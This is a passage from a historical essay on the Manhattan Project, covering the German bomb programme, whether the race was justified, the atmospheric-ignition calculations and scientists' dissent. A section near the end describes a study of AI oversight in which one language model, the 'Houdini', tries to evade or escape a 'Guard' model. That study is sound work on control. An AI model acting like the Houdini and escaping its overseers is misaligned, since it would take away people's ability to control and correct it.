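In June 1940 the committee became part of a new agency for military research under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who soon became the most powerful science administrator in the country. Wellerstein told Grace that by about 1941 the Americans thought reactors were probably feasible but bombs were too difficult to be worth pursuing during the war. They had also missed an essential idea, a uranium-235 bomb using fast neutrons. Ord writes that they did not consider it for two years, until the British told them about it.

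### The British route to the bomb

The idea came from the memorandum that Frisch and Peierls wrote at the University of Birmingham in early 1940. They proposed a bomb with about 5 kilograms of uranium-235 and expected it to release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) describes it as the first technical account of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials on either side of the Atlantic. The memorandum reached Henry Tizard, a leading government scientific adviser, who asked George Thomson to form what became the MAUD committee. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not be members, so Thomson made them consultants.

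The MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible with about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. Ord considers these estimates good enough for practical planning. The Hiroshima bomb released the equivalent of about 13,000 tons, using several times as much uranium. But the committee greatly underestimated the cost, putting a plant that produced ten bombs a year at $20 million. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that.

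The British sent their findings to the United States and heard nothing. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why. He discovered that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Oliphant told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley about the results, and both men pressed for action in Washington.

Bush had another source for the MAUD report, so the official who filed it away was probably not the only reason the bomb project was delayed. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the London office of Bush's agency sent him a draft in July 1941. Gosling adds that James Conant, a chemist and Bush's colleague, received it too. Oliphant therefore didn't bring Bush news of the report, though he may well have made its conclusions harder to ignore.

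Fear of a rival persuaded Conant to support a large programme only once he believed that a bomb would work. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him admitting in September 1941 that he had argued for shelving uranium work until the war was over. Now that he had seen plans for an effective weapon, he said, "we must do it first". Germany had been just as dangerous when he wanted to shelve the work.

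According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush went to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 without waiting for a review by the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton's committee reported on 6 November that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost between $50 million and $100 million. Bush forwarded the report on 27 November. Gosling points out that by the time Roosevelt replied on 19 January 1942, Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States was at war.

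Bush, Lawrence and Compton took control of the research from Briggs's committee. In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in charge, and by the end of the year the programme had moved from research to production.

### What the programme cost

By Ord's count, spending rose from about $15 million in the three years from October 1939, when the government's commitment was minor, to about $1.8 billion in the next three. Just over half of the total fell in 1944, when the programme took about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Elsewhere Ord gives the peak as a two-thousandth of GDP, or 0.05 per cent, but his detailed figures support the higher number. He puts the whole cost at 0.75 per cent of a year's GDP, and just over half of that is about 0.4 per cent.

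Belfield calls an effort on this scale a sprint, meaning a crash programme that takes a large share of national resources. Most of the money went on industrial plants. Those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which mainly separated uranium isotopes, took 60 per cent, and the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State took 20 per cent. The Los Alamos laboratory took only 4 per cent. About two-thirds of the spending was on construction. About 500,000 people worked on the programme at one time or another.

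Nobody agreed to that price at the start. When Bush made the final push for production in late 1942, he expected the programme to cost $400 million, less than a quarter of the final cost. He was much closer on timing, expecting bomb production to start around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. The early decisions therefore show only what Roosevelt and his advisers would risk on a project they expected to be far cheaper, not whether anyone would have approved the full cost in 1941.

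### Would the bomb have come later without the letter?

Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, argues that something like the Briggs committee might have appeared without the letter, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission and others in the government were interested, including the Naval Research Laboratory, which was looking into uranium. He also thinks the committee may not have been needed, since by early 1941 it had failed to persuade the people in charge of research that a bomb was worth building. The push came from Britain, and he thinks that without it the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. MIRI, drawing on Katja Grace's research, similarly concludes that the letter led to the committee but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

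The Department of Energy gives the letter more credit, treating Roosevelt's approval of research in October 1939 as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. That sequence is correct, but it doesn't show that the first decision was necessary for the later ones.

The best argument for the letter's importance is that it helped fund research on graphite. The committee's first $6,000 was for materials to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and the results encouraged Fermi and Szilárd to keep working towards a reactor. Reactors later made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The committee also kept some scientists working on uranium who might otherwise have gone to other war work, as Wellerstein acknowledged to Grace. Without the letter, plutonium production might have started later.

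But $6,000 was not much money. Szilárd had already paid for one experiment with a private loan, and he might have found another backer. And a delay to plutonium would not necessarily have delayed the uranium bomb, which followed the British idea and was ready for use by August 1945. Wellerstein acknowledges that his conclusion is speculative, but the record mostly supports it.

Belfield thinks that all the scientists who called for a bomb or volunteered to work on it brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. This may not conflict with Wellerstein's claim, which is about one letter. Belfield argues that the United States would not have launched a sprint without these scientists, and that after the war it would have been harder to justify spending 0.4 per cent of GDP on an unproven weapon.

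Both views can be largely right, because fear of a German bomb could have brought the bomb forward even if the letter did not. Without the letter, Frisch and Peierls would still have written their memorandum, and Oliphant would still have flown to America. Ord identifies the fear as a key motive for both the British and the American programmes, so without it much of the British work might not have happened. The letter is the most famous warning about Germany, but it may have had little effect on the date of the bomb, while the less famous memorandum from Birmingham had a large one.

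The decade itself is harder to defend. Ord supports it by comparing the building of the first bomb to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government that spent too little, or funded a weapon that turned out to be impossible, would get nothing for its money. Without a war, most governments might have waited for someone else to show that a bomb would work.

One argument against this estimate is that a peacetime government would not have needed to spend so much so fast. Spread over ten years, the whole cost would have been less than 0.1 per cent of GDP a year. The Americans paid for several expensive methods at once because they wanted a bomb before the war ended, and a slower programme could have dropped the worst of them. After the war, small teams also built working centrifuges that separated isotopes about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods. So fear of Germany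 probably did bring the bomb forward by some years, but Belfield has no calculation to support the figure of ten years.

Wellerstein gives two reasons the letter could become famous even if it mattered little. Einstein was already the world's best-known physicist, and the government encouraged the story after Hiroshima. Officials slipped the letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report. Einstein was a famous pacifist, so if even he had thought the bomb necessary, it was harder for anyone else to object.

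### Einstein's "one great mistake"

People who cite the letter as a warning often add that Einstein called it the greatest mistake of his life. Belfield repeats this, as do the notes to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt*. The source is the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling, who visited Einstein in Princeton in 1954, wrote a note outside the house afterwards, and later copied it into his diary. According to the note, Einstein said that he made "one great mistake" when he signed the letter recommending that atom bombs be made, but that the danger of a German bomb gave him some justification. A newspaper reported Pauling's account in May 1955, a month after Einstein died.

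Pauling's note is good evidence that Einstein said something like this, because Pauling wrote it down at once. But it is one man's report of a private conversation, and Einstein never had the chance to confirm or correct it in public. Retellings have changed "one great mistake" to "the greatest mistake", and they often leave out the justification. The remark is also inaccurate, because the letter did not recommend making bombs. Either Pauling compressed what he heard, or Einstein was remembering the letter in light of what followed.

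A narrower regret is better documented. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* quotes a 1947 *Newsweek* interview in which Einstein said he "would have done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb, which he could not have known in 1939.

Neither remark is evidence that the letter caused the bomb. Einstein had no inside knowledge of the programme, because the Army had refused him security clearance in 1940. In March 1945 he told Roosevelt that secrecy rules kept Szilárd from describing his work. Einstein called his own part in the release of atomic energy "quite indirect".

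## The German bomb programme the Allies feared

Germany started before any other country. In April 1939, physicists in Hamburg and Göttingen sent letters to officials that led to two projects, which *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) describes as rivals. Abraham Esau, a physicist on the education ministry's research council, ran one, and Kurt Diebner, an army expert on explosives and nuclear physics, ran the other. Within days of the outbreak of war, the army ordered Esau's side to stop and took the uranium oxide he had collected.

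On 16 September 1939 the army gathered Hahn, Bothe and other leading experimenters to discuss whether uranium could provide power or explosives. At a second meeting ten days later, the group drew up a research plan and assigned the theoretical work to Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate at Leipzig. He already saw that fission could be used in a reactor, if they found a suitable moderator, or in an explosive, if they could separate uranium-235. The army then took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, so Einstein was right when he told Roosevelt in March 1940 that the government had seized a second institute. The United States did not yet have a uranium committee at the time of the September meetings.

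### Layers, cubes and heavy water

Paul Harteck built what seems to have been the first German reactor experiment in Hamburg in early summer 1940. He wanted heavy water as a moderator but couldn't get enough, so he put about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide into a 15-ton block of dry ice. This was far too little uranium for a chain reaction.

After Bothe's discouraging test of graphite, the project depended on heavy water. The only large plant was in Norway, which Germany occupied in 1940. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put its output at 10 kilograms a month at first and 180 after Harteck improved the process. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, an attempt to build a plant in Germany stalled over disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben about prices and patents.

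In May 1942 Heisenberg and Robert Döpel tested a sphere of uranium powder and 140 kilograms of heavy water in Leipzig. It emitted more neutrons than the neutron source at its centre supplied. Fermi's team in Chicago had a similar success at about the same time, so the two countries were roughly level in reactor physics, though Fermi was already working with 32 tons of graphite. Heisenberg and Döpel estimated that a chain reaction would need about 5 tons of heavy water and 10 tons of uranium metal. Even at its best rate, the Norwegian plant would have taken 28 months to make that much heavy water. The Leipzig apparatus exploded on 23 June.

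The Germans also lost time over the arrangement of the uranium. A neutron is most useful if it leaves the uranium, slows down in the moderator and then meets uranium again. This works better when the uranium is in lumps spaced through the moderator, called a lattice, than when it is in layers. Szilárd thought of using a lattice in July 1939, and Diebner had the same idea in 1942. Diebner's cubes of uranium hanging in heavy water soon gave better results than any earlier German design, but Heisenberg kept using plates until late 1944. The date Ord gives for the first German lattice, February 1945, is correct only for Heisenberg's group.

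The last German reactor stood in a wine cellar at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, where Heisenberg's group had moved to escape the bombing and the advancing armies. It had 664 of Diebner's cubes and 1.5 tons of heavy water. The physicists estimated that it would have to be 50% larger to sustain a chain reaction. Reed reports a 2009 computer analysis that put its k at about 0.85, mainly because the cubes were too close together for the neutrons to slow down properly. At that value, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.85), or nearly seven, neutrons before the reaction dies out. A chain reaction sustains itself at a k of 1, which Fermi had reached more than two years earlier. Popular accounts nevertheless call the Haigerloch reactor nearly critical.

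### The decision of June 1942

The German army lost interest first. On 5 December 1941, as the advance on Moscow was failing, its head of research told the institutes that uranium work could continue only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future. On 16 December the army decided to cut its funding for the project and return it to the research council. Roosevelt approved the American effort about a month later.

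In early June 1942 Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and a group of senior officers. He described the military uses of fission but advised that Germany could not produce a bomb, because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker in Berlin for a large reactor, but no crash programme.

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield gives three reasons for the decision. Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. The time estimate was good, since the United States, with far greater resources, needed about three years from that summer.

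Popp and colleagues think it is misleading to say that Germany abandoned a bomb programme, because it never had one. Nobody in Germany had written anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so Speer had no concrete proposal to reject. They put the cost of the whole uranium project at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. On either account, Germany had no crash programme when the Manhattan Project began to spend heavily.

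### Alsos and Farm Hall

In 1943 Groves set up an intelligence mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and find out what German scientists had done. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, led its scientific work in France and Germany. In August 1944 the mission found Joliot at his laboratory in Paris, and he named the main people in the German project. In Strasbourg that November, the team seized the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son whom Einstein had mentioned to Roosevelt. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

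The Alsos mission reached Haigerloch on 23 April 1945. The physicists had hidden the heavy water in petrol cans at a mill and buried hundreds of uranium cubes in a field. Altogether the mission collected about 400 secret reports, and it found no trace of even the first stage of building a bomb. Goudsmit later told the Senate, Time reported, that leading German physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away" and believed the Allies were even further behind.

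British intelligence then held ten of the scientists, including Heisenberg and Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. The British government released the transcripts in 1992. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, they at first refused to believe it. The recordings indicate that Heisenberg had never tried to calculate a critical mass, though he claimed he had always known that a bomb was possible with uranium-235 and fast neutrons. Some of the group soon claimed that they had held back on purpose to keep the bomb from Hitler, which Reed calls a self-serving rationalisation. The transcripts are better evidence than later memoirs because the speakers did not know that anyone was listening, but they already had a reason to make their wartime work look better.

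### Error, shortage or reluctance

Historians disagree about why Germany never built an atomic bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. In his view, the army saw little need for a new weapon while Germany was winning, and could support only short-term projects once it no longer was. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's latest book, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes.

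Popp and colleagues' figures support the argument from resources, at least for a uranium bomb. The Oak Ridge plants cost about three times as much as the V-2 programme. By the end of the war, they used close to 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, which generated about three times as much as Germany.

A plutonium bomb was less clearly impossible. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt reactor would have needed 80 days to make the 6 kilograms in a Nagasaki-type bomb. But Germany made only about 13.7 tons of uranium metal in the whole war, while a 4-megawatt test reactor at Oak Ridge held about 100 tons. Popp and colleagues think a determined programme might just have produced a few bombs by 1944 if it had started by mid-1940, when Germany had just defeated France and did not seem to need them.

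Popp and colleagues disagree with Walker about how hard the scientists tried. The army reviewed the project in February 1942, drawing on 140 secret reports. The review praised plutonium as a possible explosive but described no practical work on it, and did not discuss fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons. Frisch and Peierls had worked out the basic physics in a few days, so lack of money does not explain why nobody in Germany did the same.

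A more sympathetic explanation is that Heisenberg did not want to. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, writes that Heisenberg thought a bomb was impracticable during the war and was happy to be confined to a small reactor. There is some evidence for this. Heisenberg helped block a plan to move a captured cyclotron, a machine that could have made the first traces of plutonium, from Copenhagen to Germany. Another physicist, Wolfgang Gentner, kept members of the uranium project from using the cyclotron in Paris. But Heisenberg may have had other reasons to protect a colleague's laboratory, and a missing calculation doesn't show whether a physicist was unwilling to do it or didn't think of it.

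I think Germany failed to build a uranium bomb mainly because it lacked the resources, and a plutonium bomb mainly because its physicists had not worked out the theory. The Allies could have looked for a plant the size of Oak Ridge, but they could not have known from outside that a handful of physicists had not done a calculation. Before 1942, therefore, finding no German factories would not have reassured them much.

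### What the Allies knew, and when

On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran American reactor work, warned Bush that Germany might be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence to go on, and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and might have started earlier. Heisenberg had spoken to Speer about two weeks before Compton's warning, and the Leipzig reactor exploded the day after it.

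In Britain, Peierls found German physics journals reassuring. He saw signs of some atomic research, but none of a large project that needed many scientists. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, by Heisenberg, Hahn, Bothe and Harteck among others. Well-known scientists were still publishing in the German journals after such names had disappeared from the American ones.

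This evidence had limits, because a government could publish papers to mislead its enemies. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British project, raised that possibility when he reviewed a German paper on isotope separation, probably in late 1941. Oppenheimer, by then director of Los Alamos, also raised it in March 1944 about a paper that made the Germans look very far behind. The Americans probably never surveyed the German journals systematically.

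Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that the British also knew by the summer of 1942 that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses, but did not tell the Americans. If so, they had a sign, though not proof, that the German work was still experimental, as Fermi's also was that summer.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not a serious threat. It had an informant in German scientific publishing, could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of industrial plants. When the British told the Americans, Groves replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but that he could not disregard it until someone had accounted for the reports of German uranium stocks and the German scientists' early interest. Preston (2017) says that the Allies did not know there was no threat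 until shortly before Germany surrendered. They were not certain until then, but they had good reason to doubt the threat more than a year earlier.

The shortage of Allied spying is all the more puzzling, as Ord notes, because the Allies put so much effort into sabotaging Germany's heavy water. It is less puzzling for Britain than for the United States, where Groves appointed a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943. American leaders may have spied little because they did not expect what they learned to change what they did. Compton's warning suggests another explanation, that he had little reason to question the fear of Germany because it helped him argue for speeding up his own project.

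### Was the race a mistake?

Belfield's case that the Manhattan Project was a mistaken race is about whether racing was the correct decision in hindsight, not whether it was justified by the evidence available at the time. Germany had no bomb to deter, and it was not speeding up in response to the American project, which its intelligence services apparently never noticed.

Allied sabotage of the Norwegian plant made heavy water scarcer, but it doesn't fully explain why Germany fell behind. The raids came after the army's withdrawal and Speer's decision, so they can't have caused either.

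A reader named Christian, commenting on *Are you really in a race?*, objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. Christian argued that when a rival's intentions are very uncertain, scepticism is not obviously the right response, and one has to weigh the possible outcomes, including a murderous totalitarian state getting the bomb first. Belfield agreed about the early choice and said that what the Americans did between 1939 and 1942 was defensible. But he thought accurate information would have been useful in 1942 or 1943, and he found it striking that the American programme did not stop when the truth came out in 1944. Another reader drew a different lesson, that anyone in a race should keep checking whether it is still on.

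The timing of the spending makes Belfield's reply persuasive. Until mid-1942, the Americans had good reason to fear a German bomb and had spent little. The heaviest spending came in 1944, after the British had reached their conclusion. The early evidence can justify starting the project, but not continuing it without checking whether the fear was still warranted.

### What checking is worth

A small example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on a check. Let p be the chance that the rival gets the weapon first if one does not race, r the share of that risk which racing removes, L the loss if the rival alone has the weapon, and C the cost of bringing the weapon forward, including any harm it later does. Racing pays when

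p × r × L > C

Suppose that r = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 5. Racing is then worthwhile only if p is above 5/(0.5 × 100), or 0.1. A government that puts p at 0.2 expects racing to prevent a loss of 10, which is more than C, so it should race. If intelligence then lowers p to 0.01, racing prevents an expected loss of only 0.5, which is less than C. The government should then stop, which leaves it better off by 4.5.

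Suppose the government's investigation is equally likely to lower p to 0.01 or raise it to 0.39, which averages out at the original 0.2. The higher value would not change the decision, because the government was going to race anyway, but the lower one would save 4.5. The investigation is therefore worth half of 4.5, or 2.25, which is nearly half the cost of racing. It is worth less if it might be wrong, or if it comes after most of that cost has been incurred.

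The answer depends heavily on L. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have been ten times worse, with L at 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.01, and the same reassuring intelligence would give the government no reason to prefer either choice. Groves's demand that every doubt be explained away makes sense if L is enormous and C is little more than money, but less sense if C includes a postwar nuclear arms race.

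The formula also compares racing only with doing nothing. The raids on the Norwegian plant were a third option, because they lowered p without speeding up the American bomb programme.

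## Two chances to stop the Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The people building the American bomb twice had reason to stop. In 1942, some of them wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they settled the question by calculation and carried on. At the end of 1944, it became clear that Germany had no bomb. This removed the reason many of them had given for joining, but only one scientist at Los Alamos left because of it.

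### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer and about eight other physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. They considered using a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of heavy hydrogen. Teller asked whether the heat might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse, in which case the reaction could spread around the world.

Hans Bethe, a German refugee who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled what followed in a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called ignition "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, his superior. Bethe worked on the problem and found that ignition was "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

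Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they are moving very fast, which requires extremely hot air. Each fusion releases energy that heats the surrounding air. But hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

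Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. They exaggerated the danger on purpose, assuming that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a fusion and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any likely reaction could. On those assumptions, each nucleus gains energy at the rate

g = ½ × n × σ × v × Q

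where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (4 × 10¹⁹), σ the cross-section for fusion (2 barns), v the average speed at which nuclei approach each other, and Q the 17.7 MeV. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, g comes to about 1.3 MeV per microsecond. Radiation removes energy at least 1.6 times as fast. At lower temperatures the losses exceed the gains by a much larger factor.

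Although a factor of 1.6 is small, no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Particles from fusion travel up to 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a ball of air of that radius would have to be hot. Heating it would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium, compared with the 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. That figure of a thousand tons assumes that all the energy went into the air, and the three physicists thought that at most 1 per cent would.

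Bethe (1946) had already explained this to the public that March. He estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of the Sun, where comparable reactions take millions of years. He calculated that even at the Sun's central temperature, water would lose heat through radiation at least 10²⁶ times as fast as fusion supplied it.

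### What they knew before the test

The first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, in a test codenamed Trinity, so the 1946 report can't by itself show what the physicists knew beforehand. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that they did the calculations only after the test, and that by one account Fermi had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere as high as 10 per cent. Matheny is almost certainly wrong about the timing. Bethe remembered his own calculation from 1942 and a better one that Konopinski made at Los Alamos. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which has not become public. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because "our conclusions" then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts, so they had reached conclusions before the test. The 10 per cent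 may be a confusion with the odds Fermi gave in 1939 for a chain reaction in uranium.

Teller's letter also suggests that some doubt remained. The 1946 report conceded a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way, and called for further work. Bethe, however, said that igniting the atmosphere never crossed his mind at Trinity. Fermi jokingly took bets on it that morning. Conant briefly thought it had happened when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

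Ord thinks the physicists deserve credit for checking, but that they did so in poor conditions, because secrecy ruled out outside review and they had a strong motive to find the bomb safe. He points to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 whose designers wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion, which was about three times as powerful as they had predicted. Ord suggests that a separate team could have repeated the 1942 analysis, and that a "red team" could have argued as strongly as possible against going ahead.

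Castle Bravo shows that good physicists can overlook a nuclear reaction. It is weaker evidence that they might have been wrong that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because the safety margins Bethe described were so large that tripling the energy would hardly have reduced them. An outside reviewer could have confirmed this in 1942, but nobody outside the project had the chance.

### Compton's three in a million

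The best-known part of the story is the worst documented. It comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the main passages. Compton told her it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Buck reported, in her own words, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

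This evidence is second-hand and dates from 14 years after the test. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The physics also counts against her version, because the calculation compares energy gained with energy lost and doesn't produce a probability. Someone could have estimated the chance that the theory was wrong, but no surviving account describes anyone doing so.

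Compton probably took the danger seriously. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's account of driving Oppenheimer to a lake to discuss it in private. The account makes it plausible that he would have stopped the project if the danger had proved real, but it doesn't establish that he set a numerical limit.

The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 90 times as high, though it calls the story apocryphal.

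### The "Compton constant" for AI

AI researchers have revived the story because it suggests that developers should estimate the risk of catastrophe, state a limit and stop if the estimate exceeds it. Engels and colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task, escapes human control. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian that companies building such systems must calculate this probability because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules.

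The paper makes a start by having language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or contain another, the Houdini. It rates them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11. It then estimates how often a chain of increasingly capable Guards would successfully oversee a Houdini whose general ability was 400 points above the first Guard's. The estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent when the Guard judged a debate, but only 9.4 per cent when the Houdini tried to escape from a fictional AI company.

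Tegmark told The Guardian there was a 90 per cent chance that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The failure rates in the harder games are close to that figure, but the games are much simpler than real oversight. The paper proposes using such results to estimate the Compton constant only after researchers have tested the method in more realistic settings. It also reports that experts disagree widely. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible.

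A risk limit for AI would also have to account for the risk recurring with each new system. If every system carries the same risk p of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after n systems is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at three in a million, that chance is still 97 per cent after 10,000 systems. With p at 10 per cent, it falls below half after seven systems.

Critics can object that nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe the way Bethe ruled out igniting the atmosphere. He worked with a well-tested theory, at energies below those physicists normally studied in the laboratory, and could check his conclusion against the stars. AI has no comparable theory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers have outlined how a developer might argue that its controls make a powerful, possibly misaligned AI safe to deploy, but that nobody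 has yet demonstrated such an argument.

This objection is strong against any precise figure, including Tegmark's, but weaker against having a limit, because a developer that can't show its risk is below the limit could be required to wait. The disagreement is then about who bears the burden of proof. At Los Alamos the physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, and the bomb still passed. With AI, the same policy might stop development for a long time, which supporters of a limit may welcome and opponents would call unreasonable.

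### Joseph Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with James Chadwick, the head of the British team. He had joined the project because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) was his first public account of why he left.

By his own account, Rotblat had a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner at the Chadwicks' house that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat also saw how long the work was taking the Americans, despite their resources, and began to doubt that Germany could finish first. He stayed another eight months. Late in 1944, Chadwick told him that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave within days and left before Christmas.

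Security officers then produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a Soviet spy. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, they let him go on condition that he not discuss why he was leaving. The Pugwash history blog's *Rotblat* (2009) also says he was not allowed to tell his colleagues, and adds that his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. Some retellings say officials threatened him to keep his reasons quiet, but neither source describes an explicit threat. Rotblat might well have felt threatened by the false accusation, though, and it kept him out of the United States until 1964.

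Rotblat's departure was less simple than he made it sound. He warned readers in 1985 that he had left out personal matters, though not because they were unimportant. His wife was trapped in Poland, where she died. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that Chadwick also had reasons to want him gone. Groves was quarrelling with the British about French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and see Joliot, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could reduce the tension by removing everyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up Polish citizenship. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" but no less noble.

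Rotblat may have wanted to leave on principle, and Chadwick may have found it convenient to let him go. If so, Rotblat's case shows that a scientist could act on the news about Germany, but it doesn't show how the Army would have treated someone it badly wanted to keep.

### The Chicago scientists object

The most organised dissent came from Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had finished most of their wartime work and had time to think about what would follow. In spring 1945 Szilárd took a memorandum about the dangers of a nuclear arms race to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

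In June a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The other members were Szilárd, Glenn Seaborg, Eugene Rabinowitch, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson and J. C. Stearns. They argued that if the United States made a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose public support, start an arms race and make international control harder. They wanted to reveal the bomb by demonstrating it in an uninhabited place.

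The Franck Report, dated 11 June, had little chance of success. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, points out that Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, had already agreed on 1 June to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. In a note forwarding the report on 12 June, Compton played down its importance and promised that the committee's scientific panel would consider it. Four days later the panel, made up of Compton himself, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, told Stimson that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

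Szilárd next wrote a petition to President Harry Truman. His first draft opposed using the bomb at all. The final version, of July 1945, said that the United States could not justify atomic attacks on Japan at least until it had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) counts between 65 and 150 signatures across the drafts, all from Chicago and Oak Ridge. The Army soon stopped the petition at Oak Ridge as a security risk. Teller took it to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him not to circulate it.

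Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilárd gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves held it until August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant marked it secret and filed it. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

Neither the Franck Report nor the petition asked anyone to stop making bombs. By the summer of 1945, even the project's strongest critics were arguing about how the United States should use the weapon and what should happen afterwards.

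### Why almost nobody left

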